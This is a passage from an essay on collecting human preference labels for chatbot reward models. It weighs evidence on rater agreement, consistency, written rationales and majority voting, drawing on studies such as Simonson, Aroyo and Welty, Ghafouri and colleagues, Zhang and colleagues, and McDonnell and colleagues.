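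Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, built a theory on this tendency. They argue that people facing a hard choice look for reasons and take the option with the most convincing ones. In one of the experiments they discuss, people filled in a missing amount so that two gift packages of cash and coupons were worth the same to them. A week later they had to pick one. Although they had set the values equal themselves, 88% took the package with more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons. They could justify that choice to other people by saying, for example, that they cared more about cash, but they had no comparable reason for picking at random.

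In another experiment, people imagined deciding which parent should get sole custody of a child. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also minor health problems and a lot of work travel. When asked which parent to award custody to, 64% chose the second parent, but 55% of those asked which parent to deny custody also chose the second parent. These figures would add up to 100% if the two questions were equivalent. They add up to 119%, which Shafir and colleagues attribute to the second parent offering more reasons both for and against.

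Answer 1 to the request for a deposit letter also combines charm with a serious fault. The wording of the box for reasons could affect the label. Raters who must explain why the winner is better may dwell on the answer's charm, while those who must explain what is wrong with the loser may notice the problem with its date.

These experiments show how people choose when nobody asks them for a reason. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) varied whether people expected that they might have to give one. He had 372 students choose between products, after promising some of them confidentiality and telling the others that classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. One choice was between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75. Some students were also offered a $3.10 beer rated 75, which makes the $2.80 beer look like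 a bargain. For others, the third option was a $2.20 beer rated 65, which does the same for the $1.90 one.

Among students promised confidentiality, the share choosing the $2.80 beer was 10 percentage points higher with the first addition than with the second. Among those who expected to justify their choices, it was 34 points higher. Across beers and cars, the effect of the inferior option was on average 17 points larger in the group that expected to justify its choices. That group also spent longer on the questionnaire (25.7 minutes against 23.0), so the group that put in more effort was also more influenced by an option that gave no good reason to change one's mind.

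This finding counts against the view that effort simply removes mistakes, but it may not carry over fully to preference annotation. Most comparisons involve only two answers, although the raters for InstructGPT ranked at least four at a time. The students also expected to justify their choices to classmates whose tastes they did not know, whereas annotators write reasons that a reviewer may never read. Simonson also predicted that the students would lean more towards the middle option in a set of three, but in the main experiment they did not reliably do so.

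Chatbot data offers a more direct test of whether the procedure affects the label. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students on a graduate course judge 720 pairs of answers, scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choosing between the two. The students agreed with one another about equally well in both formats. But the preference implied by a student's scores matched the same student's choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a possible answer. The pairs that caused serious disagreement were also mostly different in the two formats.

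Some of that mismatch would probably have appeared even if the format had stayed the same, since the people who repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their minds within three days. The students would have had to repeat the comparisons in each format to separate the effect of the format from ordinary changes of mind.

Carelessness could also explain such inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the content and wording of the question. In their data, one rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But another rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100, which carelessness would explain at least as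 well as a shifting preference.

This doesn't mean that people should answer faster, because a rater also constructs a quick preference, out of whatever they happen to notice first. Slovic endorses the advice that people who measure values should act as architects who build something defensible, rather than as archaeologists who dig up what is already there. For the deposit letter, a company would have to decide whether to please a tenant who glances at the draft and sends it, or one who rereads it first.

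### More raters and a record of their disagreements

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, object to treating disagreement as a fault. They list seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that every item has one true label, that detailed guidelines help and that one rater per item is enough.

The evidence comes mainly from crowd workers who read medical sentences and labeled how two highlighted terms were related. One sentence describes antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, and every worker marked the relation as "treats". In another, people used the insecticide DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. Workers reasonably disagreed about that one, because it implies that antibiotics treat typhus without stating it. Collecting only one label per sentence would have hidden this difference between the two sentences.

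The pattern of votes stabilized at 15 to 20 workers per sentence. That is far more than the three to five raters per pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, though the workers judging medical sentences chose from more than a dozen options, while preference raters often have two. Even with two options, a sample of 15 gives only a rough estimate of opinion. If 70% of people prefer one answer, the share in a random sample of 15 will typically be off by about 12 percentage points.

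Aroyo and Welty accept that stricter guidelines raise agreement, but say the guidelines do this by forcing people into choices they don't believe in. They call this "perfuming" the scores. One project's guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in the capital counted as placing her in the capital.

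They also argue that experts do no better than the crowd. Medical experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence did not state them, and they averaged 79% accuracy against the crowd's 81%. But this result depends on a single relation, "associated with", on which the experts scored 31% and the crowd 87%. Across the other eleven relations, the experts scored 84% and the crowd 80%. The figures therefore don't support replacing experts in general, least of all on tasks like judging a legal memo, where the rater needs to know things the text does not say.

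Aroyo and Welty filter out some disagreement. They set aside the least clear sentences, then look for workers who regularly disagree with everybody and treat them as unreliable. A later paper, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), extends the approach to tweets, news and sounds. It reports that annotation quality rose with the number of workers and then levelled off.

A wider group of researchers, often called perspectivists, want datasets to preserve the different views of raters. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of this case. They stress who the raters are as well as how many there are. In one study they cite, of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, student annotators saw less aggression than community members did, and hiring more students would not have closed that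 gap.

Munir and colleagues also argue that companies can create artificial agreement through pay. If a worker risks losing money for an unusual answer, it is safer to guess what the client wants. The review does not measure how much agreement arises this way, but the incentive exists wherever a company scores raters against each other. Munir and colleagues also mention methods that use written reasons to distinguish real consensus from low-effort answers, so a company could collect reasons from many raters without making them agree.

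### One careful rater or several quick ones

The simplest argument for more raters is a piece of arithmetic that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose each pair has a right answer and a quick rater finds it 70% of the time. If three such raters make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

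0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is 78.4% accurate, and that of five is 83.7% accurate. If writing a reason or taking extra time raises one rater's accuracy to 80%, that rater is more accurate than the group of three but less accurate than the group of five.

| Raters voting independently | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 80% of the time |
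|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 94.2% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 98.0% |

On these figures, a careful label is worth buying if it costs less than three quick ones, but not if it costs more than five. In the web-page experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, one label with a rationale was right 80% of the time, while five quick labels combined were right 86% of the time. The researchers paid 5 cents for a label of either kind, so the extra six percentage points cost 20 cents more per page. The careful label looks like a bargain there, but copying an excerpt from a web page is quick, and explaining a choice between two long answers about tax law would take much longer.

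The arithmetic also depends heavily on the raters making different mistakes. Suppose that one pair in five contains a flaw that every quick rater misses, such as a wrong date in an otherwise charming letter, and so they all choose the wrong response. On the other pairs each is right 87.5% of the time, which keeps individual accuracy at 70% overall. A majority of three is now right only 76.6% of the time and a majority of five 78.7%. One careful rater at 80% is more accurate than the five together, and adding more quick raters can't raise the majority above 80%.

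Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each rater has a 40% chance of noticing the wrong date and choosing accordingly, a majority of five gets that pair right only 32% of the time. Anthropic's crowd workers, who often preferred replies with broken links, may have shared a similar weakness.

In OpenAI's summarisation data, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time, less than the 81% the formula predicts if raters' errors are independent. Mistakes shared among the raters could explain the shortfall, as could disagreement among the researchers.

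When three raters discuss a pair before voting, their opinions are no longer independent, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than if they had worked alone. That loss may be worth accepting if one of them has spotted the wrong date.

For a question of taste, "right 70% of the time" has no clear meaning. Suppose instead that 70% of people prefer a warm letter to a brisk one. A majority of five raters would choose the warm letter 83.7% of the time, but only because the vote hides some of the people who prefer the brisk one. A reward model trained on individual labels would learn a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, while one trained on the majority verdicts of groups of five would learn ln(0.837/0.163), or about 1.64, nearly twice as much. This is why those who value disagreement object to majority voting even though they also want more raters. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing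 Ground Truth* criticises majority voting for enforcing consensus. Keeping the individual labels avoids this problem.

### Where the views part

The three views differ first on what agreement proves. Suppose requiring written reasons raises kappa from 0.4 to 0.6. McDonnell and colleagues would take this as a sign of fewer mistakes. On the theory of reason-based choice, the raters may have used the same convenient reason, and Aroyo and Welty would worry that real differences between raters had disappeared. Gold labels can settle the question when raters judge dates. When they judge tone, a company could check whether they still stand by their labels later, without being asked to explain.

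The dispute over whether reasons improve or distort a judgment need not have a single answer. Looking for a reason could help a rater notice a wrong date, but it could also lead the same rater to give polish too much weight. The effect depends largely on whether the quality that matters is easy to put into words. A wrong date is easier to describe than the warmth of a letter.

Extra time and discussion can correct a judgment or mislead the rater, depending partly on whether there are relevant facts to find. More time helps a rater who uses it to check a fact, but the rater could also use it to build a better defence of a first impression. A colleague can supply a fact that the rater missed, but on a matter of taste the colleague can offer only another opinion, and the final label may depend on who argues better.

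The views also imply different things for reward models. If effort removes mistakes, a model trained on careful labels should predict good answers better. But the same money might have bought quick labels on many more pairs, which is how OpenAI usually spent it. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so a reward model may lose little from them. A habit that raters share, such as favouring qualities that are easy to name, does not cancel out, and the model would learn it as part of what people want.

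## When higher agreement means better labels

Agreement is the easiest quality measure to collect because it needs no trusted answers to check labels against. If agreement rises after raters start writing rationales, the company can see the rise immediately, but not why the raters agree.

Suppose two raters compare pairs in which one answer is better, and each picks it 70% of the time. If they judge independently, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree on 58%. If both instead always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, they agree on every pair but each is still right 70% of the time.

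Real raters probably fall in between. If these two use the length rule on half the pairs and judge the rest independently, still with 70% accuracy, they agree on 79% of pairs. Independent raters would have to be right 88% of the time to agree that often. Agreement can also fall while labels improve. If the two raters switch from using the length rule on every pair to reading each pair independently, and reach 80% accuracy, their agreement falls from 100% to 68%.

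Low agreement reveals more about raters' accuracy than high agreement does. When two raters pick different answers, exactly one of them is right, so frequent disagreement limits their average accuracy. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time. If every pair of responses had a right answer, the average accuracy of the two groups was at most about 81%. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two raters who always agree could always be wrong.

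### Why agreement rises

Agreement can rise for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| Why agreement rose | How to check |
|---|---|
| Raters became less careless | See whether they match gold labels, and their own earlier labels, more often |
| Instructions became clearer | Ask people who never saw the instructions, such as users, whether they prefer the winning answers |
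| Raters adopted the same shortcut | Include gold pairs in which the shortcut picks the wrong answer |
| Some raters deferred to others | Compare the final labels with labels recorded before any contact |

Having raters judge the same pair twice can expose carelessness but not a shortcut, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will pick it both times. Checking raters against gold labels can also miss a shortcut, because raters who look only at length will pass if the longer answer is right in most of the gold pairs. A better test would include a pair in which a charming letter about a deposit has the wrong date and a dull one has the right date.

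There is no gold label for the letter's tone, so the company would have to ask outsiders to judge it, ideally tenants who might send such a letter. Labels recorded before a discussion show which raters changed their minds, but not whether a good argument or a forceful colleague persuaded them. Asking the same raters to judge the pair again later, alone, would help to show which it was.

What the raters agree about also matters. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling events in videos with AI suggestions, measures agreement on when an event starts and ends separately from agreement on what it is. More agreement on timing may just mean less arbitrary variation, while more agreement on what the event is could mean that real differences of interpretation have disappeared. Similarly, raters using a preference scale may come to agree on whether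 an answer is "slightly" or "much" better without agreeing any more often on which answer is better.

### Asking the same rater twice

In a test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days, with their first choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 (68.0%). They were judging answers to their own questions, so they can't have been guessing someone else's taste.

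With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and probably more because only ten people took part. The gap between strong preferences (34 of 46 repeated) and slight ones (17 of 29) could easily be chance. Moving from "slightly better" to the scale's middle option, "about the same", counted as inconsistent, so the other 24 comparisons were not all reversals.

Two raters could agree on only 68% of pairs without differing in taste. If a rater leans towards one answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, two labels from that rater will match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Two different raters with exactly the same leanings would also agree on 68%, which is in the middle of the range that people usually quote for preference data.

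*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often annotators agreed with themselves and with one another on the same items. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 200 short texts, then labelled them again two weeks later. They judged whether a text was offensive, whether it was positive, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word referred to something. On average they matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time, so changes of mind could account for most of the disagreement between workers. The researchers chose texts that had divided earlier raters, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary material.

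Abercrombie and colleagues proposed explaining disagreement by comparing how often raters repeat their own labels with how often they agree with each other. If raters repeat their own labels but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views. If they are also inconsistent with their own labels, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters careless. By this interpretation, raters held stable but different views on 14.5% of the texts, and 36.5% were ambiguous, difficult or carelessly labelled.

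In the scheme's first test, two language researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their categories did not correspond to the agreement rates. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, scoring between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The small number of workers may partly explain the mismatch, because sixteen repeated labels give only a rough estimate of how stable one text's labels are. The comparison is more trustworthy for a whole dataset than for a single item.

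Few projects collect the data for even that comparison. In a review of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. Money is not the main obstacle, since Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge one person. A rater who agrees with themselves 70% of the time in the long run could quite easily score 50% or 90% on 20 items.

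### When there may be no preference to record

Ghafouri and colleagues' position paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the strongest case for such checks. Its starting point is a finding by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random. The paper sorts raters' responses into four kinds:

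- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but answers anyway. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference carries some information, but developers should improve the question and interpret the label cautiously.
- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
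- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if the rater has not fully worked them out. Developers should train on it, and should represent differences between people where they exist.

The first test used PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases where one person gave the same answer to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One artifact was an answer that only repeated the user's words, which a rater scored 47 and 1. In the genuine case, a chatbot agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the rater scored that answer 63 and 85.

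These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at people who had changed their scores. They also took the type of content into account, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. In a much broader count of nearly 44,000 pairs of PRISM ratings, 55% differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers matched those pairs by the similarity of their prompts, so some may contain different answers that deserved different scores.

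For the second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They picked out seven pairs of similar requests. They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning, but 16.7% of the time a rater's scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points. In the other four pairs they judged one request clearly worse, but 7.9% of the time a rater scored it at least 15 points lower than the milder one.

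The most extreme rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request about raising its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters as a group scored the second version 15 points lower. The wording may have misled them, but some may have reasonably read "maximize reactor power output" as an engineering question. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others could disagree.

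### The flipped verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency changes the result of a vote. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters from each half, and from all raters together, and recorded whether most of the five scored the request above 50, the cut-off for "harmful". This test produced the paper's headline figure of 18.6% flipped verdicts.

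The detailed results suggest a smaller effect. Compared with a vote of all raters, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together that makes 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to combine both comparisons. Even 11% is probably high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with borderline requests. About 64% came from the middle of their harm scale, where a few votes can easily change the verdict.

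"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here, because no PluriHarms rater scored the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests by theme, such as privacy, and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do in general.

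This measure of consistency may penalise careful judgment. One privacy request asks how a school records grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. A rater who scores the two differently looks less consistent than one who gives every privacy question 80. That could also explain why the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, because people who condemn whole topics will find more requests harmful. The vote depends on which raters take part, but the experiment doesn't show that the excluded raters had unstable views.

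### Does inconsistency mean that no preference exists?

Higher agreement sometimes means better labels. A rater who chooses between two answers and matches their own earlier choices about half the time is no more consistent than chance, but one who picks the same answer in a pair 80% of the time has a preference. A change in an answer's score from 87 to 54 is weaker evidence of instability than a reversed choice, because the rater might still have preferred that answer to its rival on both days.

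Raters can also be inconsistent because they are indifferent. Someone who doesn't care which of two greetings a chatbot uses has no preference to report, but the form may still require a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend offering an "unsure" option and not penalising raters for choosing it. On projects that penalise unusual answers, raters will probably avoid the option even if it is there.

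The paper heavily qualifies its argument. It accepts that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. It leaves open how common the other kinds of response are and whether they harm the finished model, given that chatbots trained on such data work well in practice. It is also not known whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. The evidence justifies repeating some items, but not discarding every label that a rater later changes.

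### Agreement from rewritten instructions

Companies can also raise agreement without asking raters for a rationale, more time or a discussion. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for AI models that judge answers to questions about images. They hired experts through the firm Surge AI at $250 an hour, had three people judge each item, and revised the instructions over several pilot rounds.

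Early raters had objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor in one photograph was water or oil. Under the revised instructions, raters were to concentrate on major errors and count major omissions as well. The share of answers on which all three raters agreed about correctness then rose from 61% to 75%. When they compared two answers, "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%.

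Three raters all agree less often than two do, so these figures look low beside the usual rates for pairs. On a yes-or-no question, if three raters are not unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs agrees. The rise from 61% to 75% in unanimous agreement is therefore equivalent to a rise from 74% to about 83% in agreement between any two raters.

Better accuracy could explain the rise in agreement. If every answer were either correct or incorrect and the raters judged independently, each rater's accuracy would have risen from about 85% to about 91%. But agreement would have risen in the same way if raters had just stopped reporting small errors, and Yasunaga and colleagues report no check against independent answers. Raters may also have improved with practice during the pilots.

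New instructions can change the question raters are answering as well as make it clearer. If raters are told to ignore minor faults, one might excuse the wrong date in the deposit letter while another considers it the only thing that matters. If the company adds that any wrong date is a major error, both will choose the plain letter and agreement will rise. This improves the labels if tenants care more about the date than the tone. An experiment on rationales or discussion has to give both groups the same instructions. Otherwise, researchers may credit the extra effort with a gain that came from a change in the guidelines.

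### Why raters still disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why raters disagree in two large preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs that caused the most disagreement, so the researchers obtained the individual labels. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

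The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
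| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In two examples, raters could reasonably choose either answer. In the first, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. In the second, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described such a server, and the other displayed a command prompt as if it were one.

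Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than rater error. That is plausible, but their method can't fully establish it. They inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and their classifications agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so someone looking for a cause of disagreement will often find length. The raters also did not judge the same pair twice, so some apparent differences in taste may be inconsistency within individual raters. About a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disagreements involved errors, and more checking could have helped with those.

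The study's findings on reward models don't depend on the exact shares. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models in the standard way, on either the majority verdict or every individual label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. A chatbot trained with such a model would learn to give the answer one side preferred as confidently as if all the raters had preferred it.

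The researchers also measured how well the gap between two scores identified the pairs that strongly divided raters. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The standard models reached between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every label. An alternative model, which predicted a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard models. The improvement is modest, but developers could use such a model to find divisive pairs without paying several people to label each one.

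AI judges had a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a chatbot acting as judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether an answer that complied with a request was better than one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing human raters with this judge would make the labels more uniform but wouldn't resolve the disagreements between people.

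### Differences that persist

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. If the variation reflects the raters themselves, it should persist from item to item. In PluriHarms, people who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues also considered combinations of traits.

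Written reasons reveal more persistent differences between raters. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each verdict. The researchers trained a program to identify the rater from the label and explanation, after reducing the influence of the sentences themselves. The program was right 57.3% of the time when given one explanation and 96.4% when given 50 by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers found the same pattern among four people who judged paraphrases.

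Some of this is writing style, since one rater wrote longer explanations and another used more words like "might". But the raters also used the labels differently, and the one who used such words most often was the most likely to answer that the text did not settle the question. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that, on the same kind of task, raters whose explanations fall into the same category of reasoning usually give the same label. A company that collects reasons could therefore check whether raters who agree are also reasoning alike.

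Neither study involved preferences between chatbot answers. In that task, a rater's way of explaining might be just as stable even if their choices were not. Chen and colleagues had only one explanation per person for each item, so their data can't show whether a rater would repeat the same label or the same reason.

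## Whether writing a rationale improves the judgment

The best evidence that explaining a judgment improves it comes from McDonnell and colleagues' web-page experiment. But psychologists studying matters of taste in the early 1990s found that people who explained their choices sometimes chose worse.

### Copying an excerpt from the page

The researchers took 700 pages from a collection that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses to test search engines. NIST had already recorded whether each page was relevant to one of 43 search topics, and 54% were. Some pages had changed since then, so one of the researchers judged 200 of them again without seeing the NIST labels. The new labels matched the old ones 95% of the time.

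Workers on Mechanical Turk read a search query, a description of what the searcher wanted, and the page. They chose one of four labels, from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". The standard version of the task ended there, while in the rationale version workers also pasted in two or three sentences from the page that supported their choice. Both versions paid 5 cents. Each version had five workers judge each page, which gave 3,500 labels per version. The researchers did not screen the workers or mix in test questions, and they ignored the excerpts when they scored the labels.

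| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between workers | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a single label | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five labels combined | 86% | 92% |
| Average time for experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Accuracy here means matching NIST's judgment of whether the page was relevant at all. The researchers combined five labels using a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable.

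The times surprised the researchers because, in an earlier study, three people had taken twice as long to judge film reviews when they also highlighted the phrases that made a review positive or negative. The figures of 27 and 29 seconds cover only workers who judged at least 20 pages. These were 8% of the roughly 415 people who tried each version, but they supplied about half the labels. Everyone was slower at first, and workers took longer to reach their usual speed when they had to supply an excerpt. A company whose raters do a few tasks and leave would therefore pay more for rationales than the table suggests.

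McDonnell and colleagues think the times converged because both versions require the same mental work, since a worker has to find a telling passage anyway and the rationale version only asks them to show it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their main result, because asking workers to paste in a passage they were already looking for should not have raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The request either made people read more carefully or changed which people did the task.

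Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. If five workers are each right 65% of the time and judge independently, a simple majority will be right about 76% of the time. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer article on the same experiment, reports 84% for simple voting. Two independent workers with 65% accuracy would agree on only about 55% of pages, whereas a kappa of 0.61 requires agreement on at least 80%. Shared mistakes could explain high agreement, but they would make voting less accurate. The researchers combined the votes on the four-point scale before reducing it to two categories, which may explain part of the mismatch. The rise from 86% to 92% for five labels is probably a safer guide to the benefit than the larger rise for single labels.

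### Did careless workers avoid the harder task?

Suppose half the labels in the standard version came from people who clicked at random and were right 50% of the time, and half from serious workers who were right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy would be 65%. If the request for an excerpt drove all the random clickers away, accuracy would rise to 80% without anyone thinking harder. McDonnell and colleagues found exactly both overall figures, although nobody knows the real share of careless workers.

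Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Both versions paid the same, so workers who expected the excerpts to slow them down may have avoided the task, abandoned it or rushed. The article checks one related possibility, that the rationale version attracted more experienced workers. It found similar proportions in both versions, and accuracy rose in both groups:

| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
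|---|---|---|
| Workers with fewer than 20 tasks | 61.5% | 74.7% |
| Workers with 20 or more tasks | 63.0% | 78.5% |

This check covers only 43% of the labels because the researchers had lost some of their data by then. Experienced workers supplied at least three-quarters of the surviving labels, compared with about half of the full set, so the sample is not representative. Experience is also a poor measure of care, because workers who click at random get through 20 pages the fastest.

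A pilot study offers better evidence that the rationale version did more than deter some workers. It covered 70 pages, with eight labels per page in each version, and workers earned 10 cents for a label with an excerpt and 5 cents for a label alone. The doubled pay gave workers less reason to avoid the excerpts, yet McDonnell and colleagues report essentially the same trends. However, the higher pay may have attracted better workers. To settle the matter, researchers would have to assign workers to a version at random and count those who quit.

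If rationales improve labels mainly by deterring people who click at random, rather than by improving judgment, a team with screened raters on hourly pay, like OpenAI's in 2020, would gain little from them. The reason may not matter to a company that hires anonymous workers by the task, since its labels improve either way.

Later publications add less support than their number suggests. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* (McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, 2017) summarises the 2016 experiment without new data, and the 2020 article reanalyses the same labels. But the group collected new labels for a 2018 study of why crowd workers and experts disagree about relevance. According to Kutlu and colleagues, it pointed to different ideas of what "relevant" means as one cause. Several of its results differed from those of 2016, and they say the differences still need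 explaining.

In the pilot, the crowd's labels agreed with one another and with those of a researcher who judged the pages separately, but not with NIST's. The researcher studied NIST's labels closely but never found out why they differed. NIST had recorded only its verdicts and a description of each topic, so nobody could tell whether its judges had made mistakes or had understood the topics differently. McDonnell and colleagues think recorded reasons might have resolved this.

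### Making use of the excerpts

The gains in the table came from asking for excerpts and then ignoring them. McDonnell and colleagues also tried two ways of using them.

They first discarded labels whose excerpts resembled nobody else's. A program compared every pair of excerpts for a page and scored their similarity from 0 to 1 by how many characters matched. It rounded the highest score down to the nearest tenth to set a threshold, and kept only labels whose excerpts scored at least that high when compared with another excerpt. If the highest score was 0.67, for example, the threshold was 0.6. Combining the remaining labels raised accuracy from 92% to 96%.

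Filtering judgments by whether workers quote the same passage works if careful workers tend to choose the same one, which is plausible for a web page. But workers who want to finish quickly will paste the first sentence that supports their label, and because a page often has only one or two obvious candidates, their quotes may match too. In the 2018 study, this filter lowered accuracy.

The filter could make preference labels worse. Suppose four of five raters prefer the warm deposit letter and quote its courteous opening, while the fifth prefers the dry letter and quotes the sentence in the warm one that gives the wrong date. The filter would discard the fifth rater's label because nobody else quoted that sentence, even though only that rater noticed the mistake.

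The second use was a review. A worker labelled a page and supplied an excerpt as before. Four reviewers then saw the page, the label and the excerpt, which the instructions attributed to someone called Tom. They said whether they agreed with Tom, chose a new label if they disagreed, and explained their answer in their own words. Experienced reviewers took 26 seconds on average.

Tom's labels were right 78% of the time. The review corrected 82% of his mistakes without introducing new ones, which brought accuracy to 96%. Kappa between reviewers was 0.85, higher than in either version without a review.

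The reviewers' agreement should be treated with caution because all four had seen Tom's label before choosing their own. Psychologists call the pull of a first answer anchoring. If every reviewer had copied Tom, they would have agreed perfectly but been right only 78% of the time. Anchoring may therefore explain some of the rise in kappa but not the rise in accuracy.

It is less clear that the excerpt caused the improvement. No group of reviewers saw Tom's label without it, and reviewers also had to explain their answers in writing, which the first workers did not have to do. The fairest comparison is with five people who each supplied a label and an excerpt independently. Their combined labels were 92% accurate. With the same number of labels, review was four percentage points more accurate, a difference of about 28 pages out of 700. Filtering the independent labels improved accuracy by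 the same amount.

One label and one review together were only 85% accurate, but this figure may understate how accurate the method can be. Kutlu and colleagues explain that when the two workers disagreed, the researchers counted the page as not relevant, which discarded every correction from "not relevant" to "relevant". A company could instead accept the reviewer's label or ask a third person.

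### Pasted sentences and free text

An excerpt is an unusually restrictive rationale, and a program can check that it appears on the page. Raters of chatbot answers more often write their rationales in their own words, as the HelpSteer3 project required.

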